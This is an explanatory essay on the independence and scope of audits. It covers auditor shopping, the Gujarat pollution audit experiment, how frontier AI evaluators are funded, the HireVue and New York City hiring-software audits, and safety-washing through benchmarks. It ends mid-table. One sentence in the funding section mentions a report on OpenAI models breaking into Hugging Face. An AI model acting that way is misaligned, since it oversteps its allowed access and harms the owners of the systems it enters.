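Readers often can't find out who chose and paid the auditor or who could edit the findings, because evaluators of the most advanced models nearly always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. If nobody will say who had the right to stop publication, it is safest to assume the company did.

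### Shopping for a pass

Suppose a system has a serious fault, and each of four honest auditors independently has a 50% chance of missing it. The company is allowed to hire all four and publish any one pass. The chance that all four find the fault is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the company has about a 94% chance of getting a pass to publish. This arrangement reduces detection power from 50% with a single auditor to about 6%.

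If *k* auditors each have detection power *d*, a faulty system gets at least one pass with probability 1 − *d*^*k*. Even if each of the four catches the fault 80% of the time, the company still has a 59% chance of a pass. In the example where each auditor catches the fault 50% of the time, a company that shops for auditors and stops at its first pass needs fewer than two audits on average.

In the earlier example, a pass from one 50% auditor raised the buyer's confidence from 70% to 82%. If the company could have picked that pass from four attempts, the buyer's confidence should rise only to 71%. Even if the published report is accurate in every detail, the buyer cannot tell from it which case applies.

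Registering audits before they begin would let the buyer tell them apart. The company would have to enter each audit in a public register before the auditor gets access, naming the auditor, the version of the system, the questions and the pass mark. The result would follow, whatever it was. A buyer who knows that four audits took place, and sees all four results, can draw very different conclusions:

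| Passes out of four registered audits | Chance that the system is safe |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 97% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.4% |

A single pass would support 71% confidence on its own, but it supports less than 1% when the other three audits are failures. Registration also helps honest developers. With the 5% false alarm rate from the earlier example, a safe system passes all four audits 81% of the time, and four passes justify much more trust than one.

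These figures assume that the auditors make independent mistakes. If they all use the same tests, they will tend to miss the same faults, so shopping for an auditor gains the company less, and four passes provide little more evidence than one. A company that repairs a fault and returns for another audit isn't shopping, so the register has to record which version of the system each audit tested.

A company could still get around a register by letting several auditors test the system informally and then registering only the one that found no problems. To prevent this, the register would have to cover every time an outsider gets access for testing, and regulators and buyers would have to ignore passing results from unregistered audits. Even then, a company could choose a lenient auditor from the start.

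### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report comes from audits of factory pollution. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year randomised experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, the state had required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hired and paid. As safeguards, audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors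 were evidently not taking all the readings.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the rules there in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
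- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The other plants carried on as before. Towards the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare audit reports with actual pollution in both groups.

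Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with about 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

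The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors reported about 35 violations for every 100 that the repeat readings showed, compared with about 86 under the new rules. Some false reporting continued, and auditors' particle readings still clustered below the limit, though much less than before.

Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors joining the scheme. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, and the new rules changed their incentive to measure and report it.

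Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new rules than in the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the researchers detected no significant change in air pollution. The difference shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, because a few plants in the comparison group were extremely dirty, but the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

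The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Plants at more than ten times the limit faced closure notices or power cutoffs in over 70% of cases. Plants less than 50% over the limit faced these penalties in under 10% of cases, so they had less reason to act on a truthful report.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the plants under the new rules when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought a benefit of $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the staff who repeated the readings might eventually have started colluding with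 auditors.

The parts that transfer best to AI are taking the choice of auditor away from the company and fixing a fee that covers the work. Random assignment transfers less well because only a handful of organisations evaluate frontier AI and they specialise, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year that could all do the same job. Sending a biology specialist to test for deception would make little sense, but a regulator or independent fund could still choose the auditor by expertise. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a long time to get to know a client, and these would suit audits of AI companies.

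Repeat readings would partly work for AI audits. A second team could rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model, which would expose invented or careless results. It would not show that the tests were the right ones, because no instrument can measure a model's hidden objective as a dust monitor measures dust. Paying evaluators for accuracy requires a known right answer, so it would probably mean planting faults in test models and basing pay on how many the evaluators find.

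The effect on pollution is the result least safe to apply to AI audits. Plants cleaned up because a truthful report could lead a regulator to cut off their electricity. If an AI company agrees to an audit voluntarily and faces no penalty for failing it, more truthful reporting may not change its behaviour much. The size of the effect on auditors may not transfer either, since auditors in Gujarat routinely fabricated results and AI evaluators are not known to do anything comparable.

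### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models a market in which agencies may understate risk to win business, borrowers can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. In this model, inflated ratings are more likely when investors are more trusting, and competition between agencies can make matters worse because it gives borrowers more chances to shop for a good rating. Having more AI auditors could have the same effect if companies could still choose among them and publish only the findings they liked.

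Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that the possible outcome described in the model also occurs in practice. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-oriented ratings team. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

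Regulators made the problem harder to correct by writing credit ratings into their rules. A fund that may hold only bonds above a certain grade needs the rating even if its managers don't believe it, so a rating agency can keep its customers after losing its credibility. Gujarat's old audit market had the same weakness, because plants had to submit an audit but had no reason to pay for a truthful one. A law that required AI audits without setting a standard for them would create demand for the cheapest audit a company could pass.

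In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required borrowers to pay upfront. This weakens an agency's motive to please the borrower, because the agency keeps the fee even if the borrower dislikes the rating. But upfront payment alone doesn't stop the borrower from trying another agency.

### Who pays for AI evaluation in 2026

Evaluators of frontier AI generally rely on donations and payments from the companies they evaluate. METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, and it took no payment from OpenAI for its report on how the company's models broke into Hugging Face. It also turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office. METR announced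 in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, CNBC reports, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

METR depends little on company money but heavily on company cooperation. AI companies give it access to unreleased models and a significant number of free tokens, the units in which they measure and charge for use of a model. The free tokens benefit METR mainly because it uses them for its own research and engineering, where it would otherwise have to pay for them, as well as to test the companies' models. METR itself has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports.

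Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists since 2023, it carried out 12 in partnership with the developers and three without any company involvement. Those three covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, which anyone can download. To test a closed model before its release, an evaluator needs the developer to grant access, and one that has published an embarrassing report may worry about being refused next time. Brundage and colleagues describe this as implicit pressure to avoid findings that could put future access at risk.

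Personal ties are a further concern. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports criticism of METR's relationship with the industry and notes that its staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put considerable money into AI risk research. Having worked at an AI company doesn't make someone a lenient auditor, and critics could as easily worry that METR's donors want alarming results. Hiring from AI companies is also hard to avoid, because few people elsewhere have the skills. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

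Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to the traditional model. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside the company to test its safeguards and models. Anthropic is paying for this directly, citing the urgency of the work, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies under a separate business relationship. NPR found that the two firms' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. Readers of Accenture's findings should know about both contracts, although they don't show that Accenture will be lenient with its client.

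### Alternatives to payment by the audited company

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main objections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donors | The audited company has no hold over the auditor's income | Donations are unpredictable and may not cover a whole industry; donors may have their own agenda |
| A fund that AI companies pay into | No single company pays its own auditor | The industry still supplies the money and may influence the fund; cooperation between competitors can raise antitrust concerns |
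| Government, from taxes or a levy | Payment can come with legal powers to demand access | Politicians may influence budgets or findings; many governments lack the expertise |
| Insurers | An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money | Insurers care mainly about losses they cover; global AI risks are hard to insure |
| Business customers | They suffer if the system fails | Each can wait for another to pay; most have little power to demand access |

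Koivula and Tlaie make the most detailed case for an industry fund. Each leading company would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them, and assessors would rotate after a set period. To get started, the fund would need money and organisation from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so its independence would depend heavily on who sat on its board. The Gujarat experiment only partly supports this design, because the researchers raised the money for its central pool and the polluters paid nothing into it.

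Governments can afford to do some of this work directly. The UK's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but most countries have nothing on that scale. Insurance would need clearer rules on who is liable for harm from AI, because a developer that doesn't expect to pay for damage has little reason to buy cover or to get a good audit to lower its premium.

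Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators is especially worth studying, but they recommend no particular model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform. A government or industry adopting any of these models also has to decide who chooses the auditor. Duflo and colleagues point out that if a central pool had paid the fees but plants had still chosen their auditors, the plants could have shopped for favourable ones. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, provides for independent verification organisations, but licensing them would not by itself stop a company from picking the most lenient one.

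None of these payment arrangements guarantees access either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Under such a law, an evaluator who published a damaging report could still count on access to the next model.

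## Whether the audit measured what the public takes it to certify

Even an accurate audit, by an auditor free to choose the tests and publish the results, can mislead people if it addresses a narrower question than the one they have in mind. An auditor who finds that a hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates has not shown that it treats older applicants fairly, or that it picks people who do the job well. But the employer can call the tool "independently audited for bias", and readers may assume that the audit covered these too.

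### Comparing the claim with the test

A reader can check for this by writing down four things:

1. The public claim, in the exact words of the press release, website or sales document.
2. The property measured, meaning what the auditor counted or tested and what result would have been a failure.
3. The version and population tested: which product, which release of it, on which people or cases, and when.
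4. The gap, meaning everything else that would have to be true for the claim to follow from the measurement.

Suppose a vendor claims that its screening software is fair, but the auditor only compared selection rates by sex among one client's graduate applicants in 2024. The claim follows only if the software is also fair by race, age and disability, for other jobs and clients, and after every update since 2024. The reader can ask the vendor for evidence on each point. The same four notes work for a benchmark score that a developer presents as a measure of safety.

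Even a very good test can add little assurance if it covers much less than the public thinks it does. Suppose a vendor sells four assessments, and a serious fault, if there is one, is equally likely to be in any of them. An auditor who tests one assessment and never misses a fault has a detection power of 100% for that assessment but only 25% for the whole range. After a pass, a buyer who began 70% confident, as in the earlier example, should be about 75% confident that the range has no serious fault, but will feel certain if they think the auditor tested all four assessments.

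### The HireVue audit

HireVue, the hiring software company whose civil rights audit Goodman and Trehu criticised, had a reputation problem before it hired an auditor. In 2019, AI researchers called its analysis of candidates' faces "digital snake oil", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). Kevin Parker, then chief executive, told HR Brew that the company sought independent evaluations partly to build trust. One firm it hired was O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

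ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, the pre-built assessments that employers gave to early-career candidates. The software used recorded interview answers and games to score candidates on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability, and then ranked them. Those at the top went on to an in-person interview, those at the bottom were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest. In April and May 2020, ORCAA asked stakeholders how the software could fail. They included HireVue's staff, one of its clients, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA then reviewed HireVue's documentation and worked out with the company how to address the main concerns.

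ORCAA concluded that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but acknowledged that this "was not a comprehensive audit". It left out custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as sales for a particular client. It had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case, and warned that the case was not necessarily common or representative of the company's business. It tested whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, which doesn't show whether high scorers became good employees. It also relied on HireVue's statements about which fixes were complete. The report describes how HireVue tests for bias but gives no selection rates for any group.

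HireVue (2021) announced the result in a press release on 12 January, quoting ORCAA as concluding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." ORCAA's sentence began with "The" and referred to the pre-built assessments it had examined. By replacing "The" with "[HireVue]", the company made the conclusion seem to cover its whole range. The release's next sentence mentioned early-career hiring but called it "a representative use case", which ORCAA had specifically declined to say.

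| What to write down | The HireVue audit |
| --- | --- |
| Public claim | HireVue's assessments work as advertised on fairness and bias |
| Property measured | Agreement with the scores of trained reviewers or psychometric tests; stakeholders' concerns; HireVue's procedures against bias |
| Version and population | Pre-built assessments for early-career candidates, spring 2020 |
| Gap | Custom assessments; other candidates; performance in the job; whether HireVue completed its fixes; later versions |

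Engler (2021), in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, complained that the audit did not examine the products critics had objected to, which analysed faces or predicted how employees would perform. HireVue had stopped building facial analysis into new assessments in early 2020, but some older ones kept it until their annual review. Other critics objected mainly to the publicity. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems for bias, called ORCAA's analysis "very thoughtful" but told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021) that HireVue was undermining the whole field by turning it into marketing.

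HireVue replied that it had made the report publicly available and that the press release specified what the audit covered. Both claims are partly true, although Engler said the nondisclosure agreement prevented him from quoting the report.

Accounts also differ on who narrowed the scope. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA asked to focus on one case, which she said overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. ORCAA did not look at the software's code or training data, but Zuloaga said HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access. Engler wrote that ORCAA had proposed more holistic examinations. O'Neil declined to comment to either The Markup or Engler. The answer matters little to someone deciding how far to trust the product, because the gap is the same either way.

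The audit did lead to some changes. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech, and ORCAA found that this rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue traced much of the difference to very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. It began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap between groups in how often candidates went to a human. ORCAA does not report whether these candidates ended up with better or worse scores, so the improvement may be smaller than it seems.

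### New York City's law on hiring software

In January 2023, HireVue (2023) announced that it had hired another firm, DCI Consulting Group, to audit its algorithms for race and gender bias under New York City's Local Law 144. The law took effect that July. Employers and employment agencies in the city that use an automated tool in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates about the tool. The law also covers remote jobs that report mainly to a New York office. Violations carry penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day.

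The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the law places no duty on vendors, although most employers lease their tools and have no direct access to the training data.

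The central measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio of a group = selection rate of that group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor reports these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

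Under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so no one can pass or fail the audit. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 still complies with the law, although it may face a discrimination claim under other laws. Yet Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found early news coverage that described the law as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist".

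The required figures omit age, disability and pregnancy, all of which have long been grounds for discrimination in hiring. They also do not show whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job, or what happens when an applicant has to get past several tools and a human interviewer.

Even for sex and race, the ratio may not reflect what happens to applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate. Gerchick and colleagues list this kind of mismatch between the metrics and how employers use the tools as one of the main weaknesses of these audits.

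Missing data is another weakness, because many applicants do not state their sex or race. For example, if 200 of 300 applicants gave their sex, and a tool selected 50 of the 100 known men and 45 of the 100 known women, the measured ratio would be 0.9. If the other 100 applicants were half men and half women, and the tool selected 30 of those men and 15 of those women, the true ratio would be 0.75. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for applicants with missing data, they found that many of the tools could be violating the four-fifths rule.

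### How pooled data can hide a gap

An employer that has just started to use a tool, or hires few people, may not have enough data for an audit of its own. The city's rules therefore let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Auditors can also combine different jobs. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the audits for opaque aggregation of this kind, which can hide a gap completely:

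| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job A | 15 of 30 (50%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Job B | 7 of 70 (10%) | 2 of 30 (7%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 22 of 100 (22%) | 23 of 100 (23%) | 1.05 |

Women are selected at well below four-fifths of the men's rate in each job, yet at a slightly higher rate overall. This happens because most of the women applied for job A, which takes 36% of its applicants, while most of the men applied for job B, which takes 9%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The calculation is the same if A and B are employers instead of jobs.

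Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. If the tool selected 40% of both men and women for job A and 10% of both for job B, it would select 19 men and 31 women from the same applicants. The men's impact ratio would be 0.61, although the tool treated the sexes equally in each job.

Separate figures for each job would expose both errors, but ratios from small groups are erratic. One more woman selected in job B would raise its ratio from 0.67 to 1.0. An auditor can keep the larger sample and avoid the paradox by calculating men's and women's selection rates within each job, then averaging them across jobs with the same weights for both sexes. With equal weight on the two jobs, the men's rate is 30% and the women's is 18.3%, a ratio of 0.61. A reader who sees only a pooled ratio should ask for this figure and the number of applicants in each job.

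### How many employers complied

About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

Nobody can calculate a rate of non-compliance from these figures. An employer with no visible report online may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or commissioned an audit and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law because they cannot tell whether the law applies to it. Such an employer may be fully compliant.

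The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. The reports that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. Hiring tools may rarely produce large gaps, or employers with poor ratios may have decided that the law did not apply to them and published nothing. They had a financial reason to do so, because the penalty for one continuous violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more.

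Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report found that over 98% used applicant-tracking software. Such software doesn't always meet the law's definition, so this comparison has the same limits. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers had also replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

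In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Both work for DCI, which sells audits under this law and which HireVue hired in 2023.

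The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The department has not confirmed that these are violations, and one company may account for several. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of companies that had published something, so the sample also leaves out the employers most likely to be breaking the law. Even so, anyone who took the department's check as assurance that the published audits were sound trusted them too much.

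The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law did allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it.

### A standard that audits can meet without serving its purpose

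New York's law requires so little that an audit can comply and still leave out most of what the public cares about. A more ambitious standard can have the same problem if it is loosely worded. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studies a standard for testing probabilistic genotyping software, which US forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA from crime scenes. The software calculates how much more likely the DNA evidence is if a suspect contributed to the sample than if someone else did. The makers of STRmix, a leading program, say it had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide by March 2025.

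Before a laboratory uses the software in criminal cases, it has to run its own validation study, which Jin and colleagues treat as an audit. One purpose is to find the limits within which the software performs acceptably, such as how many people's DNA a sample may contain and how little DNA is enough. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated.

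ASB 018, a standard published in 2020 by the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, sets out requirements for these studies. Jin and colleagues checked five publicly available validation reports against its formal requirements, and all five could count as compliant. The researchers then worked out the standard's aims from its text and accompanying factsheet, and compared those aims with what the laboratories had done. The reports fell short of them at every stage, from the scope of the audit to the way it communicated the results.

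The standard provides for limits on the software's use wherever testing reveals failures, but the laboratories avoided calling errors failures in their reports and set no such limits. The standard also provides for tests of the whole process, including the analyst, whose estimate of the number of people in a DNA mixture can greatly affect the result. The laboratories mostly tested the software alone, and they left out details that an outsider would need to verify their claims.

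Jin and colleagues attribute this to how the standard is written. It leaves important terms undefined and tells laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they can do with little or no testing. A judge may still take compliance as a sign of quality. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court found that the software complied with the relevant standards, including those of the body that published ASB 018, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence.

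Jin and colleagues present evidence that a laboratory could earn the certificate without doing what the standard's writers intended. They did not set out to show that the software gave a wrong answer in any particular case. Five public reports are a small sample, and the laboratories may have done more testing than they published.

### The case for a narrow minimum

A narrow audit can be better than a broad one if its narrowness makes it possible to check. The Comptroller's staff could identify at least 17 potential problems because Local Law 144 and its rules specify what an audit must contain. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits in one dataset because all of them had to report the same ratios. If the law had only required employers to "consider fairness", as ASB 018 requires laboratories to consider various matters, each audit might have measured something different, and nobody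 could have said which were inadequate.

The alternative to a narrow audit is often no audit. ORCAA argued that HireVue's documented models could at least be audited, while many hiring decisions depend on individual human judgements that are harder to examine. Wright and colleagues note that no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers, so job seekers who avoid an audited tool cannot tell whether they will be treated better.

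Minimum requirements can also be improved over time. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe the law's tests as a minimum and list problems for other cities and states to fix, including unreliable data and the range of groups covered. They have an interest in the law's success because they work for Eticas, which built software to help employers comply. But they could draw up this list because employers had begun to publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central collection of audits, permanent copies and a standard format. Illinois has taken a different approach to the missing threshold. Since January 2026, it has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*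 (2026).

This defence works only if someone enforces the minimum, and New York City largely failed to do so in the law's first two years. The department has since agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to look into why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. An employer that publishes nothing still has little reason to fear enforcement. Lawmakers who want audits of frontier AI developers could avoid this problem by requiring every covered company to file something, even if only a signed statement explaining why the law does not apply to it.

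The defence also depends on employers describing the minimum audit accurately, which would take only a few sentences. An employer could say that an independent auditor compared the tool's selection rates by sex and race, and name the jobs and the year the data came from. It could add that the auditor did not test for age or disability bias or check whether the tool predicts job performance.

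## Whether the developer's safety claims match its safety work

A developer can describe an audit accurately and still do little to make its system safe. Safety-washing, or passing off work that adds little as a contribution to safety, takes three main forms:

- The developer relabels a gain in capability as a gain in safety.
- The developer publishes only the tests its model did well on, or runs only tests it expects the model to pass.
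- The developer uses an audit as a substitute for fixing faults, and points to the audit whenever someone asks about safety.

BBQ, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) for social bias, shows how relabelling can happen. In one question, quoted in *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025), Nancy and Donald stayed after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. The right answer is "unknown", and a model that answers "Nancy" has guessed from a stereotype. BBQ also has a second set of questions whose text contains the answer, so a model can do well on them just by reading carefully. BBQ's creators included this set only for comparison, but *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) criticises Google DeepMind for reporting scores on it as a measure of safety.

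A developer can also make a model look safer by its choice of tests. Shieh and Monroe-White reviewed ten assessments that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had made of their own models, and found 23 evaluations of bias and discrimination. To varying extents, 17 of them assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased answer or started from openly harmful material. Other researchers had found that models asked to write an ordinary CV gave women less work experience than men. Developers should test for hostile users, but a developer that calls its model "safe" based on such tests has left out most of the people who use it.

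Substitution is the hardest form to document, because an outsider would need to know which repairs the developer would have made without the audit.

Ren and colleagues describe several ways safety-washing arises. Companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants. People also tend to count anything by a well-known safety team as safety research, which requires no dishonesty. Intent is hard to prove in any of these cases, because a press release might read the same in all of them.

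The term "safety-washing" is easy to misuse. Critics can apply it to any safety work they consider unimportant, and competitors can use it to discredit good work. A fair accusation quotes the developer's claim and identifies the missing work without assuming a motive.

### When an audit is an informative signal

Suppose the label "audited" is worth 10 to any developer, in sales or goodwill, and an audit costs every developer 1. Careful and careless developers both gain 9 by buying one, so the public can't use the label to tell them apart. Now suppose the audit would cost a careless developer 15, because it exposes bad practice, and a careful one less than 10. A careless developer would lose 5 by agreeing to it, so only careful developers buy one, and the public can identify them by the label.

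The difference in cost depends on how often the audit detects bad practice and on whether anyone publishes the findings. Say the auditor charges 1, and a published finding of bad practice costs the developer 20 in lost business and repairs. If the audit detects bad practice 70% of the time, a careless developer should expect to pay 1 + 0.7 × 20 = 15. At the 5% false alarm rate used earlier, a careful developer should expect to pay 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.

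| Audit | Expected cost to a careful developer | Expected cost to a careless developer | Who buys a label worth 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Findings stay private | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Findings published, 10% detection power | 2 | 3 | Both |
| Findings published, 70% detection power | 2 | 15 | Only the careful developer |

With these numbers, an audit deters careless developers only if its detection power is above 45%. The threshold rises with the value of the label. If a government reserved contracts for audited developers and this raised the label's value to 20, a careless developer would buy even the audit with 70% detection power and hope to pass.

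The example assumes that developers know how careless they are. A developer that doesn't realize it is careless may agree to a thorough audit and learn from it. The lack of a label is also weak evidence of carelessness, since a careful but small developer may be unable to afford an audit.

Some claims of outside testing take almost no effort to make. In the 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) ticked the answer that it had commissioned external testing before release. It commented that it intended to share the model with certain independent organisations and preferred not to name them, which a developer that had arranged no testing could also have written.

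### How far safety benchmarks measure general ability

Ren and colleagues tested whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. If so, a developer can raise its safety scores by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work.

They began by giving each model a capabilities score. They collected results on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, for 27 base models and 26 chat models (base models that developers have trained further to hold conversations). They put the results in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them a set of weights, PC₁, chosen so that the weighted total spreads the models as widely as possible. The score for model *i* is that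 weighted total:

capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in results among chat models and 78% among base models. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

The researchers then compared the capabilities scores with each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher result always meant safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the order in which two measures rank the models. If there are no ties, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then for *n* models:

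ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank in the same order on both measures, except that the top two swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. 100% means identical rankings, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means reversed rankings, with the most capable model last on safety. The researchers ran the same comparison with training compute, which they could establish or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models.

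The researchers treat correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. The general ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capabilities (chat models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
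| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising very capable models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
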